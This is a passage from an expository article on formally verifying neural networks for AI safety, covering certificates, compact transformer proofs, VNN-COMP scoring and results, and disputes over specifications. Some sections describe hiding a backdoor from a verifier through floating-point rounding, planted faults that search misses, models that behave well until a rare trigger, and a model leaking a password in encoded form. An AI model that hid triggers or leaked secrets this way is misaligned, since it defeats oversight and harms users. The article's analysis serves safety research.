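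Multiplying the guarantees for each leg of a route gives a guarantee for the whole journey. The best route had three legs, each with a guaranteed success rate between 61 and 75 percent, for an overall guarantee of 33.0 percent. In the runs the researchers plotted, the combined controllers never hit a wall, so the true success rate is probably much higher. But even with a guarantee of 99 percent per leg, the overall guarantee would fall to about 37 percent after 100 legs.

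The same paper tightens these bounds by accounting for the minimum time needed to reach an unsafe state. In the example with factors of 0.5 and 1.2, x needs at least nine steps to get from 0.2 to 1. By then, the average value of V has fallen to 0.04 × 0.845^9, or about 0.009. The upper bound on the chance of ever becoming unsafe therefore falls from 4 percent to 0.9 percent, with the same certificate and world model.

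In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and two colleagues extended these certificates to properties of behaviour that goes on forever, such as a robot returning to its charger again and again. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, also from 2026, is about checking certificates while a system runs. Such checks could help when a world model is wrong, because if a machine's errors grow by 1.4, that will appear in the data. However, the warning may come too late if the first sign is an accident.

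### Compact proofs about a small transformer

Verifiers like Reluplex analyze a network's weights without using any explanation of why those weights work. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for such an explanation by reverse-engineering the weights into steps a person can follow. Jason Gross, who had worked on Coq at MIT, led a project to test whether these explanations make proofs shorter.

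In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer and 8,320 weights, and each started training from a different random point. On average, the models answer 99.92 percent of the 16.8 million possible inputs correctly. The team also checked its methods on 604 models that take lists of other lengths.

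Each theorem gives a lower bound on a particular model's accuracy over all inputs. The first part of the proof is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given any model's weights, never outputs a number higher than that model's true accuracy. The second part is a run of that program on the particular model's weights. The run is far longer than the argument, so the researchers measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

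The simplest proof is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but the number of inputs multiplies by 64 with each number added to the input. To avoid checking them all, the researchers examined the weights of one model. They found that its attention mechanism, which sets how much each input number counts, gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer. If the input is 12, 40, 41 and 7, about 77 percent of the attention goes to 41 and nearly all the rest to 40. The model then copies what it attends to into its output, so 41 gets the highest score. The other 150 models work the same way.

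The cubic proof, so called because the computation it needs grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, uses the fact that attention computes a weighted average. Take the input 10, 30, 50, 20. The last number has a special role because the model answers from that position. If the model is right on every simpler input made from 50, 20 and 10, and on every one made from 50, 20 and 30, it must also be right on the original, which mixes them. The program therefore only has to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. If the model fails on any of the simpler inputs, the program counts the original as wrong, even though the model may get it right.

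Shorter proofs avoid going through all the combinations of three. They group the numbers well below the largest, use the worst case for that group, and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies in all, and the table gives average results for five of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47 (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
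| Cubic | 2^25 (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging step | 2^21 | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with cheaper approximations of two parts | 2^21 | 28.3% |

The cubic proof is about 4 million times shorter than the exhaustive one and loses less than 5 percentage points. Shortening the proof by a further factor of 16 loses another 25 points.

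The averaging step deals with the same weakness that made the interval bound on the toy network too loose, and without it the guarantee falls by half. Suppose one part of a model contributes y and another contributes 10 − y, where y is between 0 and 10. The total is always 10, but a proof that takes the worst case of each part separately can guarantee only 0. The averaging step moves the predictable part of the second quantity into the first before taking the worst case, so the proof can guarantee 10.

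Small errors that nobody can explain are a more serious obstacle. The models' attention comes from multiplying several matrices together. When the researchers approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. This happened even though the main pattern in the attention is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so a proof that keeps only the main pattern should lose little. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a worst-case proof has to allow for 100. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel, and larger models have many more layers in which they can build up.

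The team concludes that shorter proofs seem both to require and to provide understanding of how a model works. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that matched the simplified explanation more closely. A proof could therefore serve as a test of an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete explanation will give a weak bound. The evidence for this is only suggestive. In the type of proof with the clearest trend, how well a model matched the explanation accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the bound. The team also says that the proofs led to no new kind of insight, and that the models lacked components that most transformers have.

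Dougherty considers the paper close to a negative result. He thinks that it was the last real chance to verify neural networks in time to matter, and that it showed that proofs about leading transformers would take too many resources. He also points out that Gross and colleagues' proofs are numerical calculations in ordinary machine-learning software and do not use Lean or Rocq.

The paper's figures support his pessimism, but the amount of computation may not be the main reason for it. If the cubic formula applied to a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs of 1,000 tokens, the proof would take about 10^20 operations, which a large computing cluster could perform. But the formula covers only one-layer models without the missing components. For a model with dozens of layers, nobody has the mathematical argument that the program would need, and worst-case errors would probably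 make the guarantee useless anyway. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case reasoning with estimates of what typically happens. That might scale better, but it would give up the certainty that made proof attractive.

Later work has used the method mostly as a tool for interpretability. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation of a network together, and cites two further papers on the method, Wu et al. (2024) and Jaburi et al. (2025). *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has the related but more limited aim of extending findings about a single input to a bounded neighbourhood around it. This is closer to the local robustness that Reluplex checks than to a guarantee over all inputs.

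### Specifications for open-ended behaviour

Verification researchers contributed bounds that cover every case in a stated set and a systematic search for cases that break a claim, both of which ordinary testing lacks. Both require a formula for correct behaviour. For ACAS Xu, engineers could compare the networks with the table that the networks had replaced. For the controllers, researchers defined target and danger zones using two or three variables. For the small transformers, researchers could calculate the right answer by arithmetic.

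Gross and colleagues' theorem can bound any score, not only accuracy, and they say it covers any aspect of performance "for which we have a formal specification". But nobody has a formal specification of honesty or harmlessness for a chatbot's replies. A developer could use a second model to score the replies and try to prove that the average score stays high. The theorem would then be about the second model's scores, so a harmful reply that it wrongly scored as safe would count as safe. The proof would also have to cover the weights of both models.

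Local robustness avoids the need for a full specification because it only compares a network's outputs on similar inputs. If a network labels a picture "dog", the property requires the same label for every picture that differs only slightly. But if the first label is wrong, a proof of robustness guarantees that the network will be wrong about all of the similar pictures too. Slight changes are also hard to define for sentences. Adding the word "not" changes very little of the text but can reverse the correct answer, so a model that gives both versions the same answer would count as robust even though one of its answers is wrong.

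Even if a tool could verify a leading language model overnight, its users would still have to tell it what to prove. They could start with a narrow requirement that a program can check, such as that a particular password never appears in a reply. But the model might still reveal the password in encoded form or one letter at a time, and the users would have to anticipate those possibilities in the specification.

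## Competitions and benchmarks in the two communities

Researchers who verify neural networks compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, where one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen right ones. Alignment researchers usually run a model on a sample of prompts and count how often it misbehaves. Both kinds of score can be misleading. In tests with planted faults, leading verifiers have approved networks that fail, and a model with a low failure rate can still have a fault that sampling would almost never find.

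### The rules of VNN-COMP

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the current rules. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. Researchers propose benchmarks, and a benchmark joins the main track if at least half of the teams entering tools vote for it. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which should total no more than six hours, or an average of 3.6 minutes each for 100 instances. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost.

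Entrants have a lot of influence over the benchmarks used to score them. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner, proposed or co-proposed 7 of the 24 benchmarks in the main track, and six of the report's nine authors belong to teams that entered tools. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so outsiders can check the outcome. Some benchmarks come from people with a practical use in mind. The aerospace company Collins, for example, supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last.

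A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for running out of time or answering "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer. Suppose a benchmark has 20 instances. The first tool solves 12 and runs out of time on 8, so it earns 120 points. The second solves 19 but wrongly reports the last property as verified, so it earns 190 − 150 = 40 points. The best tool on each benchmark receives a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the first tool gets 100 and the second gets 33, although the second solved seven more instances.

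The rule also determines when guessing raises a tool's expected score. If a tool has a probability p of being right, answering earns it 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is positive when p is above 93.75 percent. A tool with a 95 percent chance of being right therefore gains on average by answering "verified" without a proof. In practice the threshold is lower, because the organisers rarely know the true answer and treat a claimed proof as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. If rival tools would find counterexamples to half of a tool's false claims, the threshold falls to 87.5 percent.

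One entrant, SobolBox, works roughly this way. It samples a network's inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as verified if no violation is possible within the range of outputs it has found. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". They can still earn points because VNN-COMP rewards correct answers even when the tool hasn't proved them. On the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied, SobolBox scored 84 out of 100 in 2026 with no penalties, ahead of four other tools. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it received credit for nine "verified" answers, more than any other tool, but two penalties reduced its score to zero.

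### The 2026 results

The main track had 3,373 instances. The table shows six of the 13 tools. Penalties include those for false proofs and for invalid or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Place | Score (maximum 2,400) | Instances solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
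| SuperSimple | 9 | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| Agate | 13 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Some of the 2017 checks on the collision-avoidance networks took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each.

Penalties changed the rankings in several places. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of the 60 instances in SoundnessBench and received a penalty for the other, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved only 53 but had no penalty, and won the benchmark with 530. NeuralSAT received 94 penalties. If it had answered "unknown" each time instead, its total would have been about 1,866, which would have put it third overall, ahead of PyRAT.

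A penalty can have causes other than bad reasoning. Agate's developer traced many of its penalties to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The rules also limit the effect of penalties by counting a negative total on a benchmark as zero. NeuralSAT's −3,270 points on a benchmark of sentence classifiers therefore hurt its score no more than not taking part would have.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that one of the organisers entered as a baseline. It searches for a counterexample, then tries a standard bounding method, and stops if neither works. It still solved 46 percent of the instances. These included 149 of the 150 in a malware-detection benchmark, so benchmarks like that one no longer separate good tools from basic ones.

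Two developers built Vibecheck, which took second place, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. One of them, Stanley Bak, had written verifiers before. Vibecheck's soundness is a concern because the main evidence for it is that no other entrant refuted any of its answers. The organisers' long-term goal is to require a separately checkable proof for every "verified" answer, so that users need not trust the verifier, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

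### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually treat a network as a formula over the real numbers, but the computer that runs the network stores only a limited number of digits. In a common format called single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 comes out as 16,777,216 because the format cannot store 16,777,217. Suppose a network adds x, 1 and −x. Over the real numbers the output is always 1, so a verifier can prove that it never falls below 0.5. But if x is 16,777,216 and the program adds the three terms in that order, the output is 0, which violates the proven bound. If the program adds x and −x first, the output is 1.

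Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this weakness to attack MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They worked with networks that classify handwritten digits and small photographs. They dimmed a picture until MIPVerify only just certified that no small change could alter its label. They then found the permitted change that came closest to altering the label, and added random noise of at most two ten-millionths until rounding error changed the label of a picture still inside the certified range. They repeated the search for each of several standard ways of running the network, since each rounds differently.

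In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) considered an attacker who supplies the network, for instance to a company that accepts outside networks only if a verifier approves them. They built networks whose real robustness differed radically from what a complete verifier reported, and used the same trick to hide a backdoor from the verifier. A very small change to the weights defeated their attack, but they expected that other attacks were possible.

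Rounding matters little for a picture far from the edge of the certified range, and Jia and Rinard had to search for pictures right on the edge. An attacker can search for them too, which is largely why people want proofs. Jia and Rinard conclude that verifiers must allow for rounding both in their own calculations and in the program that runs the network, and that patches and parameter tuning cannot fix the problem. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor.

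In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples in the competition violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one that accepted only exact violations and one that allowed a tolerance of a millionth. With the tolerance, SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, NNV's from 0 to 19 and CORA's from 2 to 20, and NNV and another tool swapped places in the rankings.

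Allowing a tolerance can penalise a tool that is right. Suppose a tool proves that an output stays below 1, and the output's true maximum is 0.9999995. With a tolerance of a millionth, the input that reaches this maximum counts as a counterexample, and the tool receives a penalty. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has had to meet the specification exactly. If the output misses by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample earns full points, but the organisers do not penalise other tools for it. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both score 10. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because the reference program that checks the counterexamples also rounds.

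### Planted counterexamples

Cross-checking verifiers against one another misses an error if none of them can find the counterexample. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team proposed a benchmark on small vision transformers and left out most of the instances in which an attack could easily find a counterexample. The verifier Marabou reported that every remaining property held. No other tool could find a counterexample, but Marabou's result later turned out to be unsound.

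Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, responded by building networks with known faults. For each chosen input, they picked a nearby point and trained the network to misclassify it, while also training it to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attacked the finished networks far more heavily, with up to 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 random starting points, and kept only the instances in which they found no counterexample. This left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples, spread over 25 of the 26 networks, and a verifier that approves any of these 206 instances must be wrong.

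Three of the four verifiers they tested did so. Marabou's 2023 version approved 29 of the 206, including 19 of the 20 on vision transformers. Its developers suspected a problem in how it used an outside solver, but did not find the exact cause. One setting of α,β-CROWN approved 10, all in networks with average pooling, which shrinks an image by averaging small squares of pixels. NeuralSAT had the same error. Both tools relied on a library written on the assumption that neighbouring squares never overlap, but in these networks they did. The library's developers fixed the bug after seeing the test cases.

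The two tools agreed that a property held because they shared a library and had the same bug, so agreement between tools does not always provide independent confirmation. To the field's credit, people who work on α,β-CROWN helped create the test that exposed the bug. PyRAT approved none of the faulty instances it could run, but it could not run the vision transformers, where Marabou did worst.

The vision-transformer benchmark is still in the competition. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported verifying all 200 of the benchmark's properties, while α,β-CROWN verified 123. Nobody produced a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. It may have made a real advance, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks, and under the rules there is no way to tell whether all 200 proofs are correct or this is a repeat of 2023.

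### What sampling misses

Alignment evaluations usually concern behaviour that nobody can define formally, such as deceiving a user, so people or another model have to grade the replies. Suppose an old model deceives users in 30 of 1,000 test conversations and its successor does so in 15. That is fairly good evidence that the successor is more honest in conversations of this kind. A verification researcher would say that both models fail, since a single counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs. Almost every chatbot fails by that standard, so it does little to help a company choose between two models.

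Sampling gives weak evidence about rare faults. In one of Zhou and colleagues' networks, which had 25 inputs that each varied over a range of 1, moving from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified point required changing no input by more than about 0.00026 on average. If the faulty region were a cube extending 0.00026 in every direction from its center, a random sample would hit it about once in 10^82 attempts. A test of a million random inputs would almost certainly find no failures, and that result would be almost no evidence that the fault was absent.

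The attacks on these networks were searches, and they failed to find the hidden faults. People who test chatbots also search for failures, in addition to sampling, so they could miss such faults too. Zhou and colleagues trained the faults in on purpose, so the result does not show that language models contain them. It matters most for threat models in which somebody has hidden a backdoor in a model, or in which the model itself behaves well until it meets a rare trigger.

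Verifiers avoid this mistake only when they are sound, and sound verifiers often fail to reach a conclusion. Zhou and colleagues also included instances without planted faults, and on their simplest image networks, which have 25 or 75 inputs, the tools verified between 7.5 and 47.5 percent of these within 100 seconds. By contrast, an alignment researcher testing a commercial chatbot can always obtain a numerical result.

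That number soon goes out of date, because it describes one version of a model and companies often release a new one within months. A proof also covers only one set of weights and no longer applies if anyone retrains the network. Verification researchers can run the same tool on the new weights to attempt another proof, and alignment researchers can reuse the same test prompts until models have learned to pass them or have seen them during training.

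Verification benchmarks also become less useful over time. Researchers proposing a 2026 benchmark argued that many existing instances had become too easy or remained too hard to tell modern verifiers apart. They rewrote the networks in old instances to make them harder to analyse while still computing the same function. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 instances. The organisers want tools to be tuned less to particular benchmarks, and they want a fixed set of problems for measuring progress from year to year.

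### Benchmarks on chatbot safety and verified code

The VNN-COMP benchmark closest to alignment concerns is safeNLP, a set of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers. One classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, a question a chatbot should answer honestly. The other deals with medical questions.

The benchmark's creators take a sentence, generate rewordings of it, and use a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They then draw the smallest box that contains all of these lists, and the verifier must prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. The best tools settled all 1,080 instances in 2026, finding that the property held in 418 and failed in 662.

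These results are harder to interpret than those for the aircraft networks. A counterexample is a point in the box, but it may not correspond to any sentence. A proof does not cover rewordings that fall outside the box. It also covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 weights, and not the much larger language model that produces the numbers it classifies. The creators suggest using verified classifiers as filters for larger systems, which is a more modest and achievable goal than verifying the chatbot.

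AI-written code suits both communities better, because programs can have exact specifications. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct. The paper calls this vericoding, in contrast to vibe coding, where a person describes a program in ordinary language and the result may have bugs. Its co-authors include Quinn Dougherty, the former critic, and Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI.

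The benchmark contains 12,504 formal specifications, of which 6,174 are new problems. A model succeeds if the language's own checker accepts its program and proof.

| Language | Specifications | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus (for Rust programs) | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | 7,141 | 27% |

The three rates are not a direct comparison of the languages because the sets of problems differ. Part of the gap probably comes from automation, since Dafny and Verus pass most of the reasoning to an SMT solver and Lean does not.

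This benchmark combines practices from both fields. A proof checker decides each case, so no grader has to judge whether an answer looks right, and the result is a success rate for a particular group of models. It also goes out of date as quickly as an alignment evaluation. Bursuc and colleagues report that language models' success rate on the narrower task of verification alone in Dafny rose from 68 to 96 percent in a year. Their 2025 figures for vericoding therefore probably understate what newer models can do.

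A failed attempt does no harm in this setting. If a model submits 100 wrong proofs and one right one, the checker rejects the 100 and the user keeps the one. VNN-COMP needs its penalty for wrong answers because most of its tools give a verdict without a proof that anyone else can check.

The checker cannot make up for a weak specification. If the specification required only ordered output, a sorting function that always returned an empty list would count as a success. The success rates therefore measure how often models satisfy the specifications, not how often they write the program somebody wanted. Bursuc and colleagues also found that adding a description in ordinary language did not significantly improve performance. One possible reason is that such a description helps most where the formal specification leaves something out, and the checker does not test those parts.

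### A division within verification

Verification researchers do not all share VNN-COMP's norms. In July 2026, organisers presented the competition's results in Lisbon at a large gathering of logic and verification conferences. The same event hosted ACV 2026's *First Workshop on Abstract and Concrete Techniques in Verification*, whose organisers describe a field with two branches, one studying the mathematical meaning of systems and the other developing algorithms to verify them efficiently. Experiments are "virtually a must" in the algorithmic branch but not in the semantic one, and the workshop's organisers write that these different orientations have made it hard for the two to communicate.

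This is a documented case of differing norms hindering collaboration, though the account comes from people promoting a workshop and concerns only verification. It also shows why it is risky to generalize about how "formal-methods people" judge evidence. A researcher from the algorithmic branch who joins an alignment project will already be used to benchmarks, baselines and rankings, while one from the semantic branch may have built a career on theorems and never run an experiment.

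The organisers of ACV 2026 think the branches are moving closer together, as more theorists build working tools and more tool builders look for general theories. They cite AI as one reason for urgency, because systems that learn from data are hard to model in logic. To help, they followed each 20-minute talk with 10 minutes of discussion, so that people from different backgrounds could ask what the speaker meant.

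## Disputes over specifications and threat models

Computer scientists were arguing about what a program proof establishes decades before anyone proposed using proofs to make AI safe. Later evidence has answered some of the early objections. The objection that nobody can prove a specification right still stands, and most of the current disagreement over using proofs for AI safety is about that.

### The 1979 attack on program proofs

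De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". Their main argument was that program proofs would never get the scrutiny that leads mathematicians to believe a theorem, because program proofs are long, shallow and too dull to read. Someone with a new mathematical proof explains it to colleagues, who look for mistakes, restate it in their own terms and use it in other work. This can take time; Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for 11 years before another mathematician found the flaw.

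They also pointed out that a program's requirement begins as an informal idea, so the step from that idea to a formal text must itself be informal. *Insertion Sort* quotes the computer scientist Perlis to students on this point. Real specifications are also long and peculiar. For example, the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates.

A programmer who received the message "VERIFIED" would know that the program matched its specification, but not whether the program was safe or what it would do outside its limits. De Millo and colleagues feared that the message would make engineers careless. The designers of Euclid, a language for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, reasoning that verified programs should not have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this attitude to faith in the Titanic.

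The journal printed replies that November under the heading *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, could not recall a case in which a proof would have helped. In his experience, the expensive errors were in specifications. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17 percent of maintenance time, while improvements requested by users took 40 percent. This supports his point only loosely, because users also ask for changes when their needs change.

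Leslie Lamport, who worked on the theory of concurrent programs, defended proof. He compared testing to geometry before Euclid, when people could only try a theorem on a few diagrams. He compared a program without an argument for its correctness to a conjecture. W. D. Maurer, a verification researcher, separated program correctness from specification correctness and conceded that nobody can prove what users want. A verified program might send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification did not forbid it. He still thought programmers should prove the part they could, and offered to verify a two-page cheque-writing program for about $10,000.

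In their response, printed with the letters, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrote that there was no objective evidence that verification worked as well as even unsystematic testing, and that there were only testimonials from the people who did verification.

In 1979 it was fair to complain that verification lacked independent evidence, but tests of CompCert and of verified distributed systems have since supplied it. De Millo and colleagues also predicted that a verifier would never report success on a real program, but seL4 is a clear counterexample. Nobody has to read its proof, because the proof checker's small kernel checks every step.

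De Millo, Lipton and Perlis saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original, while Maurer expected proofs about unchanged parts to carry over. The seL4 team's experience supports both views, since some changes were quick to re-verify and others were not. On specifications, the later evidence favours De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, because testers found many of the remaining bugs in verified systems in their specifications.

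In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) looked back on the article with mixed feelings but still asked, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" He also stressed that a good mathematical proof explains why a result is true and helps people prove new ones. By that standard, running a small transformer on every possible input is a poor proof of its accuracy, and the shorter proofs by Gross and colleagues, which depend on how the model works, are better. A reader of Lipton's post replied that most of the field had given up on perfect software and wanted to find more bugs at lower cost, so a specification only had to be useful. This is a good answer for ordinary software but less reassuring where a single failure could be catastrophic.

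The philosopher James Fetzer reopened the dispute in the same journal in 1988. He distinguished a program as a text, about which people can prove theorems, from the same program running on a physical machine, which people can only observe. A theorem about addition does not guarantee that a particular chip adds correctly. Ten computer scientists replied in 1989 that he had distorted the aims of their field. Engineers have since extended proofs closer to the physical machine, as in Kumar's verified computer, but its proofs still do not cover the physical circuit.

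A similar argument appeared in an alignment forum discussion titled *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains?* The questioner worried that people might solve alignment and die anyway because of a race condition, a bug that occurs when two processes use the same data at the same time. One person replied that nobody can prove safety properties because they are "statements about the world, not about mathematical objects". That is true of safety as a whole, but a proof can still rule out race conditions in the software that trains or runs a model.

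Another reply gave a better example of the limits of proof. If developers get the sign of a reward function wrong, training will push the system towards what they wanted to avoid. A proof that the code matches its specification will not reveal the error if the specification contains it too.

### Omohundro's appeal to history and logic

In a 2025 online comment, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, called the 1979 article a tragic peak of scepticism about formal methods. He said it had set computer science back by decades and blamed the same attitude for today's insecure software.

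The article may have discouraged some researchers and funders, but cost is a simpler explanation. Even Maurer called verification "hideously expensive" in his letter defending it. In 2014, Robert Constable still considered proof too expensive for wide industrial use.

Omohundro's main claim about AI is that a complex system without a proof of safety is probably unsafe, because powerful AI systems will find and exploit every flaw. The HACMS red team's success against the original vehicles gives this claim some support.

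He also cites Gödel's completeness theorem, which he takes to mean that every safety property a system really has must have a formal proof. The theorem is more limited. It says that if a statement is true in every situation that a set of axioms allows, then it has a proof from those axioms. (The axioms must be in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists".)

Suppose a pipe bursts above 10 bar and its pump never exceeds 8 bar, but the axioms limit the pressure only to between 0 and 12 bar. The pipe is safe, yet this cannot be proved from the axioms because they allow a pressure of 11 bar. The lack of a proof may therefore show only that the description is incomplete. Engineers could measure the pump and add an axiom that it never exceeds 8 bar, but the proof would then depend on their measurements.

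### Hatfield-Dodds's three objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, the maintainer of Hypothesis, criticised three arguments for formal verification in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He said he was speaking only for himself, and he liked formal verification and wanted it in a portfolio of approaches. Nora Ammann, another co-author of the 2024 paper, wrote a response, to which Omohundro added his own comments.

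Hatfield-Dodds objected that even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. He added that simplifying the task by treating floating-point numbers as real numbers would make the conclusions irrelevant. His second claim seems too strong. Jia and Rinard's attack showed that rounding can defeat a proof, but only for inputs very close to the edge of the certified range.

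Omohundro agreed that proofs about the weights of transformers are unlikely to be practical. He proposed putting a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the world. Like the box that Dougherty proposed, it lets an answer through only with a valid proof that the answer meets a specification. Suppose a company wants a delivery route of under 100 kilometres that visits 50 addresses. Finding one may be hard, but anyone can check a proposed route by adding up the distances, without trusting the AI or understanding its weights.

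This avoids the problem of size but works only for tasks with a formal specification. A gatekeeper could not check, for example, whether a chatbot's advice about a family quarrel was kind or wise.

Hatfield-Dodds also objected to relying on a world model. He told the framework's advocates that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because they must now convince people that the model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why.

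Omohundro replied that every branch of engineering uses simplified models successfully. Chip designers, for example, follow layout rules that give strong guarantees that a chip will behave as intended. He argued that a proof about the software is enough if attackers can reach a system only through its digital channels.

Judging a formal world model can be easier than judging a system's code. A doctor, for example, can judge equations for how blood glucose responds to insulin without understanding the code of an insulin pump. But this requires someone who can judge the model, and no such expert exists for the effects of a general-purpose AI on society. Nobody seems to have tested whether a team that builds a formal world model finds more dangers than a team that spends the same time on threat modelling.

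The third objection concerns proposals to build verified software with AI's help instead of building generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds supports building verified software, but not as a substitute for generally capable AI. He expects machine learning to keep outperforming explicitly written programs at what it does best, so people will continue to use it and will still have to deal with its risks. He also thinks a tool can easily become an agent, because a user can repeatedly ask it for the best action and have a robot carry it out.

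Omohundro answered that an AI with no goals of its own, which only accepts formal problems and returns solutions with proofs, could solve any problem people want solved. He agreed that people could turn such tools into agents, and said his work aimed to build infrastructure that could withstand such agents.

This does not fully answer the point about competition, since a company that skips the gatekeeper can sell a product that does more. In an earlier discussion, Omohundro wrote that his designs for a safe end state require every AI to run under a single proven infrastructure, and that the period before then is the riskiest. He also noted that models small enough to run on phones might soon be able to cause harm, which would make such a system harder to enforce.

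### Dickson on modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson wrote a longer criticism in 2024, using the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing as one example. Engineers used formal verification to rule out malfunctions caused by flaws in the landing software. They did not prove that the rover would land safely or that its computer would not short-circuit. According to the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk, so eliminating software failures would reduce the failure rate only to about 40 percent.

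He argued that a proof about threats involving people would need a detailed model of human bodies or minds. In 2022, researchers simulated a very simple cell of about 2 billion atoms for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complex. A simulation would also need data about the person's starting state, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

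Omohundro replied that a proof does not have to simulate anything, and gave the example of a weight on a spring. If the spring has stiffness k and the weight has mass m, position x and speed v, then without friction the energy

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

never changes. Since ½mv² cannot be negative, x can never be further from zero than √(2E/k). If someone pulls a 1-kilogram weight half a metre from rest on a spring with k = 4 newtons per metre and lets go, E is 0.5 joules and the weight never goes beyond half a metre. This holds for all time, and nobody has to calculate the path.

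The same kind of reasoning produces certificates for controllers. But another participant doubted that anything so neat exists for complex cognitive systems built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that their behaviour would probably be hard to predict in detail, but he hoped to prove that it would stay within set limits. Those limits are also unclear for misinformation, another of Dickson's examples, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

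Omohundro also pointed to the world's 5 million bridges, most of which stand because engineers follow well-tested rules. He argued that a proof assistant such as Lean could check that an AI's bridge design follows the same rules. A critic answered that the rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and that a designer who wanted it to fall could follow every rule and exploit whatever the rules leave out. Omohundro agreed that present engineering practice would probably not withstand a powerful adversary, but he saw this as a reason to write better rules and prove more about them.

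Omohundro cited the 2024 collapse of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which a container ship struck after losing power, as an example of flawed safety engineering. Another commenter replied that a proof about the ship's design would not show that managers approved it without cutting safety features, that the shipyard followed it, or that the crew maintained the ship. Omohundro answered that robots will do much of this work, and that formal rules could then cover every stage from raw materials to maintenance. That might eventually make more of the process checkable, but it would not have helped in Baltimore.

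Someone else objected that Dickson had overstated the 2024 paper's goal, which was a bound on the probability of harm rather than certainty. Dickson replied that even a guarantee of at most a 1 percent chance that a machine would produce a dangerous pathogen would be of little interest. That is true of a 1 percent bound per order, which would allow about 100 failures in 10,000 orders. But a bound of one in a billion per order would be very useful, because it would limit the chance of any failure in 10,000 orders to about 1 in 100,000. Dickson's better argument is that even a weak bound would probably require a model almost as detailed as a strong bound would.

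### DNA synthesis as a test case

In 2023, Max Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that DNA-making machines should not run without a proof of safety, and that AI systems should not design biochemicals unless they are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds said meeting these requirements would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson made the same point using his figures on cell simulation.

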